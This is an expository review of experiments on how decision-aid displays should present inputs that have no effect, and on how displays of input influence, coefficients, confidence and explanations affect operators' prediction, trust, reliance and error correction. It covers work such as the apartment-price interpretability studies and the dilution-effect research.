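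## Experiments on showing inputs that have no effect

Few operators get practice cases like these, so much of what they believe about a system comes from its screen. If the screen shows only the inputs the system uses, operators have less reason to think it uses anything else. This is the main argument for withholding an input, which means leaving it off the display or not asking the operator for it.

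Suppose the airport advisor's screen also listed the number of shops in each terminal and the number of aircraft waiting to land, neither of which the advisor uses. A pilot choosing where to divert doesn't need to know about the shops, but might well reject an airport where twenty aircraft are already waiting. A designer who hid every unused input would therefore hide the number of waiting aircraft as well as the number of shops.

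There are two further arguments for withholding inputs that have no effect. Irrelevant inputs may draw attention away from those that matter, and someone has to find and enter every value the system asks for. The time spent on data entry can mostly be calculated. If a medical decision aid asks for five facts it never uses, each takes 8 seconds to look up and type, and a nurse consults the aid 45 times in a shift, the unused fields take half an hour. Removing them saves that time but doesn't improve the advice, since a typing error in an unused field can't affect it. The claims about attention and about what people assume are harder to settle.

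### Irrelevant facts and weaker conclusions

Some of the evidence on attention comes from research on how people judge one another. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated the dilution effect in 1981 by giving people useless facts along with a useful one. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, recount that people made confident predictions of a student's grades when they knew only that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants he kept, they moved their predictions towards the average, sometimes a long way.

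By the rules of probability, a useless fact should change nothing. Let $H$ mean that the student has high grades and $L$ that he has low grades, and suppose that facts $a$ and $b$ are unrelated among students with the same grades. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid a, b)}{P(L \mid a, b)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(L)} \times \frac{P(a \mid H)}{P(a \mid L)} \times \frac{P(b \mid H)}{P(b \mid L)}$$

The last two fractions are likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly each fact favours high grades over low ones. If students with high and low grades are equally likely to keep plants, the ratio for plants is 1, and including it doesn't change the odds calculated after accounting for study hours.

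Tetlock and Boettger repeated the experiment with 160 undergraduates. They chose facts that at least 80% of students in a pretest had rated as worthless for predicting grades, for example that the person described played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month. Half of the participants expected to explain their impressions in a recorded interview. The rest believed their answers were confidential. The experimenters told everyone to predict a grade average of 3.0, the norm at their university, if they found nothing useful in the description. The table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0.

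| What participants knew | Confidential answers | Expecting an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The irrelevant facts reduced the effect of study hours by nearly half when answers were confidential, and by more than four-fifths when people expected an interview. Results were similar in a second scenario, about whether a therapy patient was likely to be a child abuser.

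The participants' written thoughts show that those who expected an interview worked hard to find meaning in the useless facts, which may explain the result. One learned that the student had never dated anyone for longer than two months, took this as a sign of emotional instability and expected his grades to suffer. Operators often have to justify their decisions to a supervisor or an inquiry, so they may be more like the interview group. But each combination of conditions had only ten people, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

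Professional training doesn't remove the dilution effect. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (2017) describes two experiments in which irrelevant evidence diluted auditors' judgments of the risk of fraud. The effect was significantly smaller when the auditors answered in frequencies instead of probabilities.

Irrelevant facts don't always weaken a conclusion. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that such facts change how well a person fits a category. On their account, an irrelevant detail that fits the stereotype of a diligent student could strengthen a prediction of high grades, while one that doesn't fit would weaken it. In a master's thesis on hiring, Seth found that plainly irrelevant information had no effect on how people judged candidates, but information that merely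 seemed relevant changed how they ranked candidates and made their judgments more variable. If the same is true of displays, showing a plainly irrelevant input such as the number of shops would do little harm, and a designer should worry more about unused inputs that look important.

### More extreme is not always more accurate

People in the dilution experiments drew firmer conclusions when they saw only the useful fact, which seems to support withholding inputs that have no effect. But the student was fictional, so the experiment shows that people were inconsistent but can't show whether his grades should have been put at 0.58 or 0.32 from the average.

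An experiment can settle this if the correct answer is known. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* describes one that asked people to judge likelihood ratios for simple perceptual stimuli, so the researchers could check each judgment against the true value. Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020) report five such experiments in *A dilution effect without dilution*. They found the usual dilution effect, but people judged the mixture of useful and useless evidence accurately and overestimated the useful evidence when they saw it alone.

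These results suggest that hiding an irrelevant item would have made people's judgments worse. This may depend on people noticing that something is missing. Someone who expects two pieces of evidence and gets one may guess the other, but a pilot who has never seen terminal shops on a display has no reason to guess about them. The risk is greater when a designer removes an input that operators are used to seeing, because they may wonder about its value or assume that the system still uses it.

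### Do people assume that what they see matters?

Another explanation of the dilution effect is that people in conversation normally mention only what is relevant, so a participant may reasonably assume that an experimenter who mentions houseplants has a reason to. An operator may likewise assume that the designer of a display had a reason to show an input, and a request to type in a value could suggest even more strongly that the system needs it.

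Igou and Bless (2005, *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*) tested this explanation by giving people good or bad information about a product. Irrelevant information reduced the effect of the useful information, but not when the experimenters gave people reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied.

Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found at best weak support for the conversational explanation. He also presented new data and a meta-analysis, and concluded that conversational rules don't cause the dilution effect. Igou objected, and Kemmelmeier defended his conclusion in *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened When Nondiagnostic Objections Are Added?* (2007).

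The dispute matters to designers because it affects whether a label can solve the problem. If an irrelevant input does harm only because people assume it is there for a reason, a note beside it saying "not used by the advisor" should remove the harm. But if the harm comes from the way people combine evidence, they could read the note, believe it and still let the input affect them, so designers would have to take the input off the screen.

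These experiments asked people to judge a student, a patient or a product. People may treat irrelevant facts differently when they predict what a machine will do, especially after learning which facts it uses.

### Apartment prices with two inputs or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, told people how many inputs a model used and measured how well they predicted it, followed it and corrected it. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The task was to estimate the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York City with the help of a model that calculated a weighted sum. The screen always showed the same eight facts about each apartment:

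- bedrooms
- bathrooms
- floor area
- total number of rooms
- days on the market
- maintenance fee
- distance to the subway
- distance to a school

One version of the model used all eight. The other used only bathrooms and floor area:

$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

For each version of the model, some people saw the coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others did not, which made four groups. The first two experiments also had a fifth group with no model. The researchers picked ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000, as it was on the screen. All four groups therefore got the same advice on these apartments, so any difference between them came from what people knew about the model.

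The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They practised on ten apartments. For each one, they saw the model's price, estimated the real price and then learned what it was. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they predicted the model's price, saw it and gave their own estimate of the real price. The second experiment had 750 participants and was almost the same, except that the researchers divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to typical American ones.

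People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model predicted its output much better than people in any other group. The table below uses the published statistics to compare each pair of groups. It shows the change in average prediction error, in units of the standard deviation between people in the same group.

| Change in what people knew | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
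| Model uses two inputs instead of eight, coefficients hidden | 0.28 lower | 0.17 lower |
| Coefficients visible instead of hidden, two inputs | 0.63 lower | 0.76 lower |
| Coefficients visible instead of hidden, eight inputs | 0.18 higher | 0.31 higher |

The first row is the most relevant to unused inputs. Both groups saw eight facts about each apartment and no coefficients, but one group knew the model ignored six of the facts. This knowledge seems to have helped a little, although the difference in the second experiment could be due to chance. Visible coefficients helped much more when there were only two. If errors follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.63 means the average person with visible coefficients did better than about 74% of those without them.

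People predicted slightly less accurately when they saw eight coefficients than when they saw none. They may have lost track while trying to multiply and add eight numbers in their heads. The coefficient for rooms may also have confused them, because the eight-input model subtracted money for each additional room to allow for the way the number of rooms rises with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

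### Following the model

Knowing more about the model did not make people more willing to use it. In both the first and second experiments, people who saw the two coefficients gave final estimates for ordinary apartments that were about as far from the model's price as those of people given the eight-input model with hidden coefficients. People with a model would have done better on average by copying its price, but they still did better than the group with no model.

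The distance between a person's estimate and the model's price doesn't show how much the model persuaded them, since the person might have chosen a similar price anyway. In a third experiment with 1,000 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked for estimates of all twelve apartments before introducing the model. They then calculated

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

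Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $u_2$ is the final one and $m$ is the model's price. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a model price of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The two-input model with visible coefficients had no significant advantage over the eight-input model with hidden ones on this measure either. It also did not matter whether the researchers said the eight-input model's prices came from a model or from a human expert.

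That comparison changes both the number of inputs and whether the coefficients are visible. In the full results, which separate the two changes, participants followed the advice slightly less when they could see the coefficients in the first experiment and slightly more in the third, so showing the coefficients had no consistent effect.

Knowing the coefficients may also have influenced people's own estimates. In a pilot version of the third experiment, people saw the model between apartments. Those shown the two coefficients gave first estimates closer to the price the model was about to show, probably because they had begun to use $350,000 per bathroom as their own rule. An operator who does this becomes a less independent check on the system, because their judgment will repeat its mistakes.

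### Catching the model's mistakes

The last two apartments in the first experiment tested whether people could tell when the model was wrong. One, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model priced it at $1,190,000. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both versions of the model priced it at about $1.5 million because they added a large amount for each bathroom and ignored the number of bedrooms.

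People with the model gave higher estimates for both apartments than people without it. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model's price less than those who could not, and ended about $37,000 closer to it (about 2.5% of the price), according to the published analysis. In the second experiment, the gap was about $6,700 on a price of $150,000, or roughly 4.5%.

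Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had two explanations for this. People who saw the coefficients may have been too busy with the numbers to notice the odd layout. They also predicted the model's high price more accurately, and could still see that prediction while making their own estimate, which may have pulled the estimate up. People who didn't see the coefficients tended to expect the model to predict a lower price, because they wrongly assumed it would allow for the odd layout. This mistaken belief about the model's inputs may have improved their estimates.

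In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and their first estimate stayed on the screen. Those who could see the model's coefficients were no worse than the others at correcting the model. Estimating first may have made people look at the layout, or given them a lower number to start from.

The fourth experiment separated these possibilities by not asking people to predict the model's prices. All 800 participants had the two-input model. They saw the three-bathroom apartment and a 350-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at $1.14 million. People who could see the coefficients again corrected the model less, and this time their predictions of its prices could not be the reason, since they had made none.

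Half of the participants saw a red message on these two apartments about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. They corrected the model more than participants who didn't see the message. Among those who saw it, people with visible coefficients did as well as the others on the larger apartment. On the smaller one they may still have done slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

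The message's effect is consistent with the idea that the coefficients had distracted people, but doesn't prove it, because telling participants exactly what was odd and what to do about it could help even someone who had not been distracted. A real system would also have to detect odd cases by itself, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to do this.

### Bedrooms as an unused input

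The apartment experiments kept all eight facts on the screen in every group, so they tested what people knew about the model, not what happens when a designer removes an unused input. A direct test would give two groups the same two-input model and the same description of it, but hide the other six facts from one group. The researcher would need to compare both how well the groups predicted the model's output and how well they corrected its errors, since hiding the facts could improve prediction but make correction worse.

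Withholding every input that the model didn't use would have been harmful for the unusual apartments. The two-input model never used the number of bedrooms, so the screen would have shown only three bathrooms and 726 square feet. That might have seemed a little cramped, but nobody could have known that there was only one bedroom. The red message in the fourth experiment worked by drawing attention to a number that the model ignored.

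In general, a supervisor can improve on a system's advice only by knowing something the system doesn't, or by making better use of the same information. Relevant inputs that the system doesn't use are an obvious source of such knowledge. A display could omit these inputs and still pass Degani and Heymann's formal check, because an unused input such as the number of bedrooms doesn't help anyone predict the two-input model's output.

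### Landing a probe on Mars

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) also provides evidence against withholding. Its online participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and had to decide whether to land a probe. The "AI Mission Computer" that advised them was a script with fixed answers, so they were not learning how a real model used its inputs.

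Everyone saw six charts describing the proposed landing, including speed, heating and a confidence level. One group first saw three screens about the conditions: the positions of the navigation satellites, the dust storms near the landing zone and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. A second group saw the same screens and answered a question about each, and a third group saw none of them. Everyone decided whether to land or abort before seeing the computer's recommendation, and could then change their decision.

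The study had two phases of 90 people, each of whom made ten decisions. In the first phase, the computer's recommendation was always right. Before the recommendation appeared, the judgments of people who had seen the conditions usually matched it 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for people who had not. Because the recommendation was always right, these percentages also measure how accurate people's own judgments were. After it appeared, all the groups agreed with it about 90% of the time, so the harm from hiding the conditions could not be seen in the final decisions alone.

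The harm appeared in the second phase, where the computer was right only 60% of the time and failed in certain weather. When its advice was wrong, people who had seen the conditions were significantly less likely to accept it, but they still accepted about 40% of the wrong recommendations. Across all recommendations, seeing the conditions made no significant difference to final agreement, as expected if it raises agreement with good advice and lowers agreement with bad advice.

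Participants who saw the conditions also reported more mental demand and effort, which gives some support to the claim that additional information takes attention. Their reported trust in the computer's abilities did not differ significantly.

Some of the improvement may have come from a reliable hint instead of the information on the screens. After people judged whether the conditions were safe, the computer showed them its own verdict, which was always correct. The group that never saw the conditions didn't get this verdict. All the participants were beginners, and Srivastava and colleagues designed the computer's errors so that beginners could detect them.

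The screens showed information that the computer supposedly used, so the study tested what happens when used inputs are hidden. The argument also applies to inputs that a system ignores, because a dust storm threatens the probe whether or not the computer accounts for it. The commander would need to see storms even more if the computer ignored them.

### Which inputs to leave out

Unused inputs that are also irrelevant to the decision, such as the number of shops in the terminal, should stay off the display, and the system shouldn't ask for them. Leaving them out certainly reduces data entry. The dilution experiments show that irrelevant facts can change people's judgments, but we are only inferring that they would also change how an operator predicts or follows a machine's advice. If operators are used to seeing an input that a designer plans to remove, the designer should tell them that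 the system doesn't use it.

A setting with no effect in any situation belongs in the same class. People can also waste time adjusting it, like the user who cleared cookies to get rid of unwanted videos. If the setting controls some other function, designers can move it to that function's panel.

An unused input that is relevant to the decision, such as the queue of aircraft or the number of bedrooms, should stay in view with a label saying that the system ignores it, because people tend to assume that a system uses any relevant input. The apartment experiments provide some evidence that people predict a model's output better when they know which of the displayed facts it uses. They also show that people correct a model more when a message points out an important fact that it ignored. No participant saw a label beside each unused input, so the label's effect on a working pilot or physician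 is an inference.

The operator should also be able to look at such inputs before the advice appears. In the third apartment experiment and the Mars studies, people formed their own judgment first, but none of these studies compared this order with the reverse with all else equal. When time is short, a warning limited to unusual cases would take less attention than a full set of readings.

The display should include inactive inputs because they can become decisive, as the fuel margin does when the aircraft has been holding for long enough. It should show that a small change to the input has no effect now, and how large a change would affect the advice. This rule follows from the definition of an inactive input, and none of the experiments described here tested it. Operators could misread "no effect now" as "never used", so the wording needs to be tested with them.

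## Experiments on displays that report influence or sensitivity

In the apartment experiments, people who saw a model's two coefficients predicted its prices well, but they were no more willing to follow it and were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes. A display can therefore help by one measure and fail by another. Researchers who show people how inputs drive a system's advice have measured four outcomes:

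- simulation accuracy, or how well a person predicts the system's output
- trust, usually a rating on a questionnaire
- agreement with the advice, which is how often or how far the person follows it
- correct decisions, judged against the true answer

Agreement and correct decisions are easy to confuse because following good advice improves both. Suppose that a decision has two options and the advice is right a share $a$ of the time. If a person follows a share $p$ of the right advice and a share $q$ of the wrong advice, then

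$$\text{agreement} = a\,p + (1-a)\,q, \qquad \text{correct decisions} = a\,p + (1-a)(1-q)$$

Suppose advice is right 80% of the time, and a person follows 70% of the right advice ($p$) and 60% of the wrong advice ($q$). This person agrees with 68% of the advice and decides correctly 64% of the time. One new display makes the person follow all advice more often, raising both $p$ and $q$ by 10 points. Another helps the person spot bad advice, lowering $q$ to 30% and leaving $p$ unchanged. Either display raises correct decisions to 70%, but agreement rises to 78% with the first and falls to 62% with the second. If the advice were right only half the time, the first display would not improve decisions.

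### Showing how an aid uses its cues

In an early experiment, Seong and Bisantz (2008, *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust*) had participants identify aircraft with an automated aid. They varied the aid's quality and whether participants received a description of its judgment in terms of the lens model. Participants who received the description performed significantly better and could compensate for a poor aid. Their trust also matched the aid's quality more closely, which is more useful than a general rise in trust.

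Lens-model information can include more than the weights an aid gives to its cues. *Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012), a chapter on the same framework, describes it as information about both an agent's judgment policy and its performance. Someone who learns that an aid performs badly can discount its advice without knowing which cue it misuses. The improvement is therefore good evidence that the information as a whole helped, but weaker evidence that knowing the weights did.

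In *The Effect of Information Analysis Automation Display Content on Human Judgment Performance*, Bass, Baumgart and Shepley (2013) had 32 participants predict air traffic conflicts from noisy sensor readings, as in the experiment by Bass and Pritchett. The display showed the automation's estimate alone or with the automation's strategy, the variability of the readings, or both. Everyone's judgments improved after they saw the automation's estimates. Participants who also saw the variability did significantly better than those who saw only the estimate.

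A heading error of 3 degrees shifts the predicted path by about 1 nautical mile after 20 miles of flight and by about 3 miles after 60, so the same reading deserves less confidence when the aircraft is far away. An operator who knows only the automation's formula wouldn't know this. Bass and colleagues recommend showing information about the task environment but don't make the same recommendation for strategy. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate benefit from showing the strategy. Bass and Pritchett had earlier found that strategy information affected agreement with the automation, which is a different outcome.

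A display of contributions had a clearer benefit in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment on managing uninhabited vehicles. An automated recommender compared two plans. In its most detailed form, the display had three bar graphs, one for each of the vehicles' capabilities. Symbols above each bar showed the environmental factors the recommender had considered and how much each had added to or subtracted from the score. People used the automation more accurately with this display, but information about the recommender's confidence did not help. The display also marked the better vehicle on each capability and showed the projected outcome of each plan, so the contributions may not account for all of the improvement.

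### Explanations of learned models

Most experiments on machine-learned models use ordinary volunteers instead of operators. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, ran randomised experiments with four kinds of explanation:

- feature importance, which ranks the inputs for the model as a whole
- feature contribution, which credits each input with part of the present prediction
- nearest examples, which are similar cases
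- counterfactuals, which are altered cases for which the model would predict something else

Participants predicted either whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or what kind of forest covered a piece of land. Wang and Yin tested whether each explanation improved people's understanding of the model, their awareness of its uncertainty and the calibration of their trust. Many of the explanations improved none of the three in the forest task, a subject people knew little about. In the reoffending task, which was more familiar, feature contributions improved more of the three than the other explanations did, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve the calibration of trust.

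It makes sense that familiarity matters. Someone told that altitude counted strongly towards a prediction of spruce forest can judge the prediction only if they know something about where spruce grows. Pilots and physicians have such knowledge in their own fields, so explanations might help them more than they help volunteers. However, the two tasks compared also differed in ways other than familiarity.

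Contributions and counterfactuals can also point to different inputs. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, 2020) defines a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs, with no unnecessary members, whose change would change the decision. It shows that an input with a large importance weight may not affect the decision. Weather is such an input in the airport example. It contributes −6 to airport B's lead over airport A, and runway contributes +6, so a display of contributions would give the two inputs bars of equal length. If B's runway score fell to A's level, the advice would change to A, but if B's weather score rose to A's level, B's lead would grow from 4 points to 10 and the advice would stay the same.

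*Features of Explainability* (2022) compared counterfactuals with causal explanations, which state the reason for a decision, and with plain descriptions. Counterfactuals were better than descriptions, and slightly better than causal explanations, at helping people reason about which inputs affected the system's decisions. Compared with causal explanations, people found counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. Causal explanations produced marginally better accuracy than descriptions but lower subjective ratings, so a designer choosing between these two by ratings would have picked the less informative display.

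A counterfactual resembles a distance to change, but it may alter several inputs at once. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), an experiment on loan decisions, generated its counterfactuals with the program DiCE because DiCE produces varied cases that a person could act on. Such cases can show a rejected applicant a way to get the loan, but a supervisor watching one input fall needs to know the point at which that input alone will reverse the advice.

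In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), participants could search for that point themselves by editing a defendant's profile and watching the AI's prediction change, with the original profile still on the screen. This is the closest of these designs to a sensitivity display, although participants had to choose which input to change and by how much. The training also included a quiz on which inputs counted for and against the prediction. Participants considered the interactive version more useful, but their decisions improved little.

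### Random highlighting and better decisions

A display can improve decisions even when it gives no accurate information about the inputs. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether a text was deceptive. Some people saw the words LIME had identified as influential, some saw similar examples, and some saw randomly chosen words highlighted. All three displays reliably improved people's decisions.

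Random highlighting can't teach anyone which words the model relied on. It may have made people read more carefully, or it may have made the system look more competent so that they followed it more, which improves decisions when the system is more accurate than the person. An experiment that compares an explanation only with no explanation can't rule out these effects, so a random or scrambled version of the display is a valuable control.

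Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a related weakness in earlier research. Explanations had improved decisions only in studies where the AI alone was more accurate than both the unaided person and the person working with the AI, so people would have done best by copying the AI. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. Its advice improved the participants' decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. People who saw explanations accepted more of the advice whether or not it was right, so $p$ and $q$ in the equation above both rose.

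*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) compared people who had no AI, an AI prediction, or a prediction with an explanation, and reached a similar result. Predictions tended to improve accuracy, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations added a meaningful improvement. People could partly tell when the AI was wrong, and explanations did not significantly change this. Nitsche, Kühl and Vössing undertook a meta-analysis because some studies report better decisions with explanations and others report negligible effects.

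### Collision avoidance at sea

A designer can also tell operators, before they start work, which inputs a system uses. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied this with a simulated ship and an aid called Caskade, which advised turning left, turning right or staying on course. Caskade gave each turn a penalty from 0 to 1 for each of three factors: how close the ships would pass, how far the turn would take the ship off its route, and whether it broke the collision regulations. It added the penalties with equal weight and recommended the turn with the lower total.

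The 72 psychology students in the first experiment learned about the three factors but not the formula. Caskade gave its advice 16 seconds into each scenario, and the student then had 8 seconds to pause the scenario and choose a manoeuvre. The advice was wrong in 4 of the 32 scenarios that required a turn. Students followed 72% of Caskade's correct turn advice and 68% of its wrong advice.

Pharmer and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment in which Caskade ignored the collision regulations. Agreement with turn advice was 66% in that experiment. From the earlier experiment to this one, agreement with advice to turn left, which goes against the regulations, rose from 48% to 61%, and agreement with wrong advice fell from 85% to 68%. They conclude that students accepted left-turn advice more readily because they knew the aid had taken the regulations into account and still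 recommended it.

This is weak evidence for the effect of naming the inputs. The aid's algorithm changed along with the instructions, and the researchers did not assign people at random to the old and new versions. The paper also gives two sets of figures for the earlier experiment, perhaps because they cover different scenarios. Its introduction puts agreement at 71% overall and 63% for left turns. Compared with those figures, most of the improvement disappears. The discussion of the first experiment also reports that ships passed at safer distances than before, but the general discussion reports no difference.

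The second experiment used random assignment but tested a different kind of information, Caskade's confidence in each recommendation. All 56 students knew the three factors, and half of them also saw the confidence rating. The rating had no significant effect on agreement (75.3% with it and 72.2% without), on the distance between the ships or on trust. On wrong advice, agreement was 60.6% with the rating and 51.3% without it. This difference could be due to chance, but a designer would want the rating to reduce agreement with wrong advice.

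The ratings may have been part of the problem, because they ranged only from 65% to 80% while the aid's actual accuracy varied much more widely.

| Scenarios | Number | Displayed confidence | Share of advice that was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 12 | 65–69% | 59% |
| Moderate | 11 | 70–74% | 73% |
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% |

The aid was always right in the easy scenarios and wrong two times in five in the hard ones, but a student who believed the ratings would have expected it to be only slightly better in the easy ones. Students in both groups followed the advice less as the scenarios got harder, with the rate falling from 80.6% to 64.3%. They received a score after every scenario, and may have learned from it how much worse the aid was in the hard ones.

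Written explanations also did little to help people find a hostile ship. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, recruited 128 people online. Each participant moved their own ship one step at a time and watched which of six others reacted, either by closing in or by copying the participant's movements. An aid highlighted the most suspicious ship, and half of the participants also saw a written explanation of why it had chosen that ship. The aid made people faster and more accurate, but the explanation had little effect on any aspect of performance. Patton and colleagues suggest that people may not attend to printed explanations, which compete with the task for attention.

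### Car prices and harmful reliance

Displays of input contributions could do harm if people took them as proof that the AI was competent. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 people recruited online. For each of twelve cars, participants decided whether it was worth more or less than $15,000, received an AI's advice and could then change their answer. Of the participants, 102 saw the advice with a chart of SHAP values and 98 saw only the advice. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its input data so that it was right only half the time. Participants received no feedback on their performance.

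The researchers counted positive consultations, in which a participant dropped a wrong answer for correct advice, and negative consultations, in which a participant dropped a correct answer for wrong advice. Participants averaged 0.60 positive and 0.995 negative consultations over the twelve cars, so the advice lowered the number of correct answers overall.

The effect of the explanations was small. The published correlations and averages imply roughly the following figures for the two groups.

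| | With SHAP values | Without | Correlation with having explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative consultations per person | 1.14 | 0.85 | 0.105 |
| Positive consultations per person | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.039 |

With 200 people, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.105, positive or negative, about one time in seven. Explanations did raise people's sense that the AI was transparent by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The correlation between explanations and trust in the AI's competence was only 0.097, which could also be due to chance.

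Matschak and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanations can increase harmful reliance. They base this on a statistical model of how people's attitudes relate to one another. In the model, people who found the AI more transparent also trusted it more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes went with more negative consultations. Once the model accounts for trust and responsibility, a greater sense of transparency goes with fewer negative consultations. The three paths add up as follows:

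$$\underbrace{0.796 \times 0.265}_{\text{through trust}} + \underbrace{0.664 \times 0.327}_{\text{through responsibility}} - \underbrace{0.255}_{\text{direct}} \approx 0.173$$

The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the sense of transparency, which weakens the evidence. A person inclined to think well of computers may call the AI clear, call it competent and follow its advice, whatever the display shows. The sum of 0.173 describes how people who found the AI transparent differed from those who didn't. The effect of the explanations is this sum multiplied by their effect on the sense of transparency (0.192 in the model), or about 0.03, which is close to zero. The experiment suggests a plausible way a display could mislead people, but doesn't show that this one did so to any important extent.

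### The wider record on transparency

Automation researchers usually discuss these displays as part of transparency, which covers much more than the influence of inputs. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed controlled experiments in safety-critical fields published between 2000 and the start of 2021. Their search found 1,714 articles, and 17 met their criteria. Just over half of those 17 concerned military tasks, many of them with uncrewed aircraft.

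The review found that transparency generally seemed to improve people's awareness of the situation and their performance, without adding mental workload, when they responded to an automated agent's proposals or supervised the agent. Two earlier reviews found inconsistent effects. Each covered five experiments, two of which appeared in both.

Much of this evidence concerns displays of an agent's plans and state. Eight of the 17 experiments used a scheme that divides transparency into levels. In one of them, the display for a robotic squad member showed its current resources, then its priorities, then the expected consequences for its resources and how uncertain this information was. A soldier could use this information to predict what the robot would do next without learning which sensor readings had determined its priorities. The review's favourable trend therefore applies to showing what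 an agent is doing and the predicted results, and can't establish that a list of sensitivities would help.

A confidence rating describes how likely the advice is to be right, not what the advice depends on. A rating of 70%, for example, would not let a pilot predict whether a change in fuel or weather would reverse the recommendation. Showing confidence did not help in the experiments with uninhabited vehicles or Caskade, although Pharmer and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which it did.

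### Whether people look

A display can't affect people who don't consult it. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, had people play attorneys who predicted whether prospective jurors would support a terminally ill patient's right to end his or her life. The jurors were real respondents to a 1993 survey. Participants saw each juror's age, political party, alcohol use, attendance at religious services and opinion of premarital sex. They could also click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction and the probability that it was right. They knew the equation had been right for 77% of the people whose data were used to build it.

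The first experiment had 114 students, about half of whom had access to the equation. Those who had received the right answers during an earlier block of jurors clicked the button for 30% of the jurors in the final block, compared with 43% for those who had received no answers. Students with access to the equation were right 65% of the time, compared with 61% or 62% for those without it. The equation was right for 74% of the jurors it had not been built on. Even a rule based only on the juror's opinion of premarital sex would have been right 70% of the time.

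Overconfidence explains some of this neglect. After the task, students estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Those who had received answers estimated 49% on average and those who had not estimated 61%, but both groups had been right only about a quarter of the time. A second experiment with 148 paid participants produced similar click rates, from 26% to 48%.

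In the third experiment, 75 students first judged 60 jurors without the equation. Half of them then saw a graph comparing their confidence with their accuracy and answered questions about it from memory. These students later clicked the button for 68% of the jurors, compared with 48% in the other group, and they were right more often (68% against 64%). People therefore neglected the equation partly because of what they believed about themselves, and the researchers could reduce this neglect without changing the equation or its display.

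The button revealed the equation's prediction but not its weights, so the experiments don't measure how often people would consult a sensitivity display. The rate could well be lower, since people can use a prediction as it is but have to interpret a list of sensitivities. Professionals neglect aids too. Sieck and Arkes describe an emergency room where physicians used an accurate heart-disease aid on only 2.8% of patients once its use became optional. If a designer puts distances to change behind a button, many operators will probably never see them.

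### Why a gain in one outcome may not reach the others

The table compares the effects of several displays on the four outcomes. A dash means that the comparison has no result for that outcome.

| Display | Simulation accuracy | Trust | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens-model information (Seong and Bisantz) | – | Closer to the aid's quality | – | Better |
| Variability of the readings (Bass and colleagues) | – | – | – | Better |
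| Two visible coefficients (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | Better | – | No consistent change | Sometimes worse when the model erred |
| Explanations from an AI as accurate as the person (Bansal and colleagues) | – | – | Higher, for right and wrong advice | No added gain |
| Confidence rating (Pharmer and colleagues) | – | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| SHAP values (Matschak and colleagues) | – | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

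Simulation accuracy may not improve decisions, because a pilot who can predict that the airport advisor will recommend B may still not know whether B's runway is long enough for the aircraft. It is most useful before the advice appears or changes, when it lets an operator prepare. Most of these experiments showed the advice and asked for a decision at once, so participants had little opportunity to benefit from predicting it.

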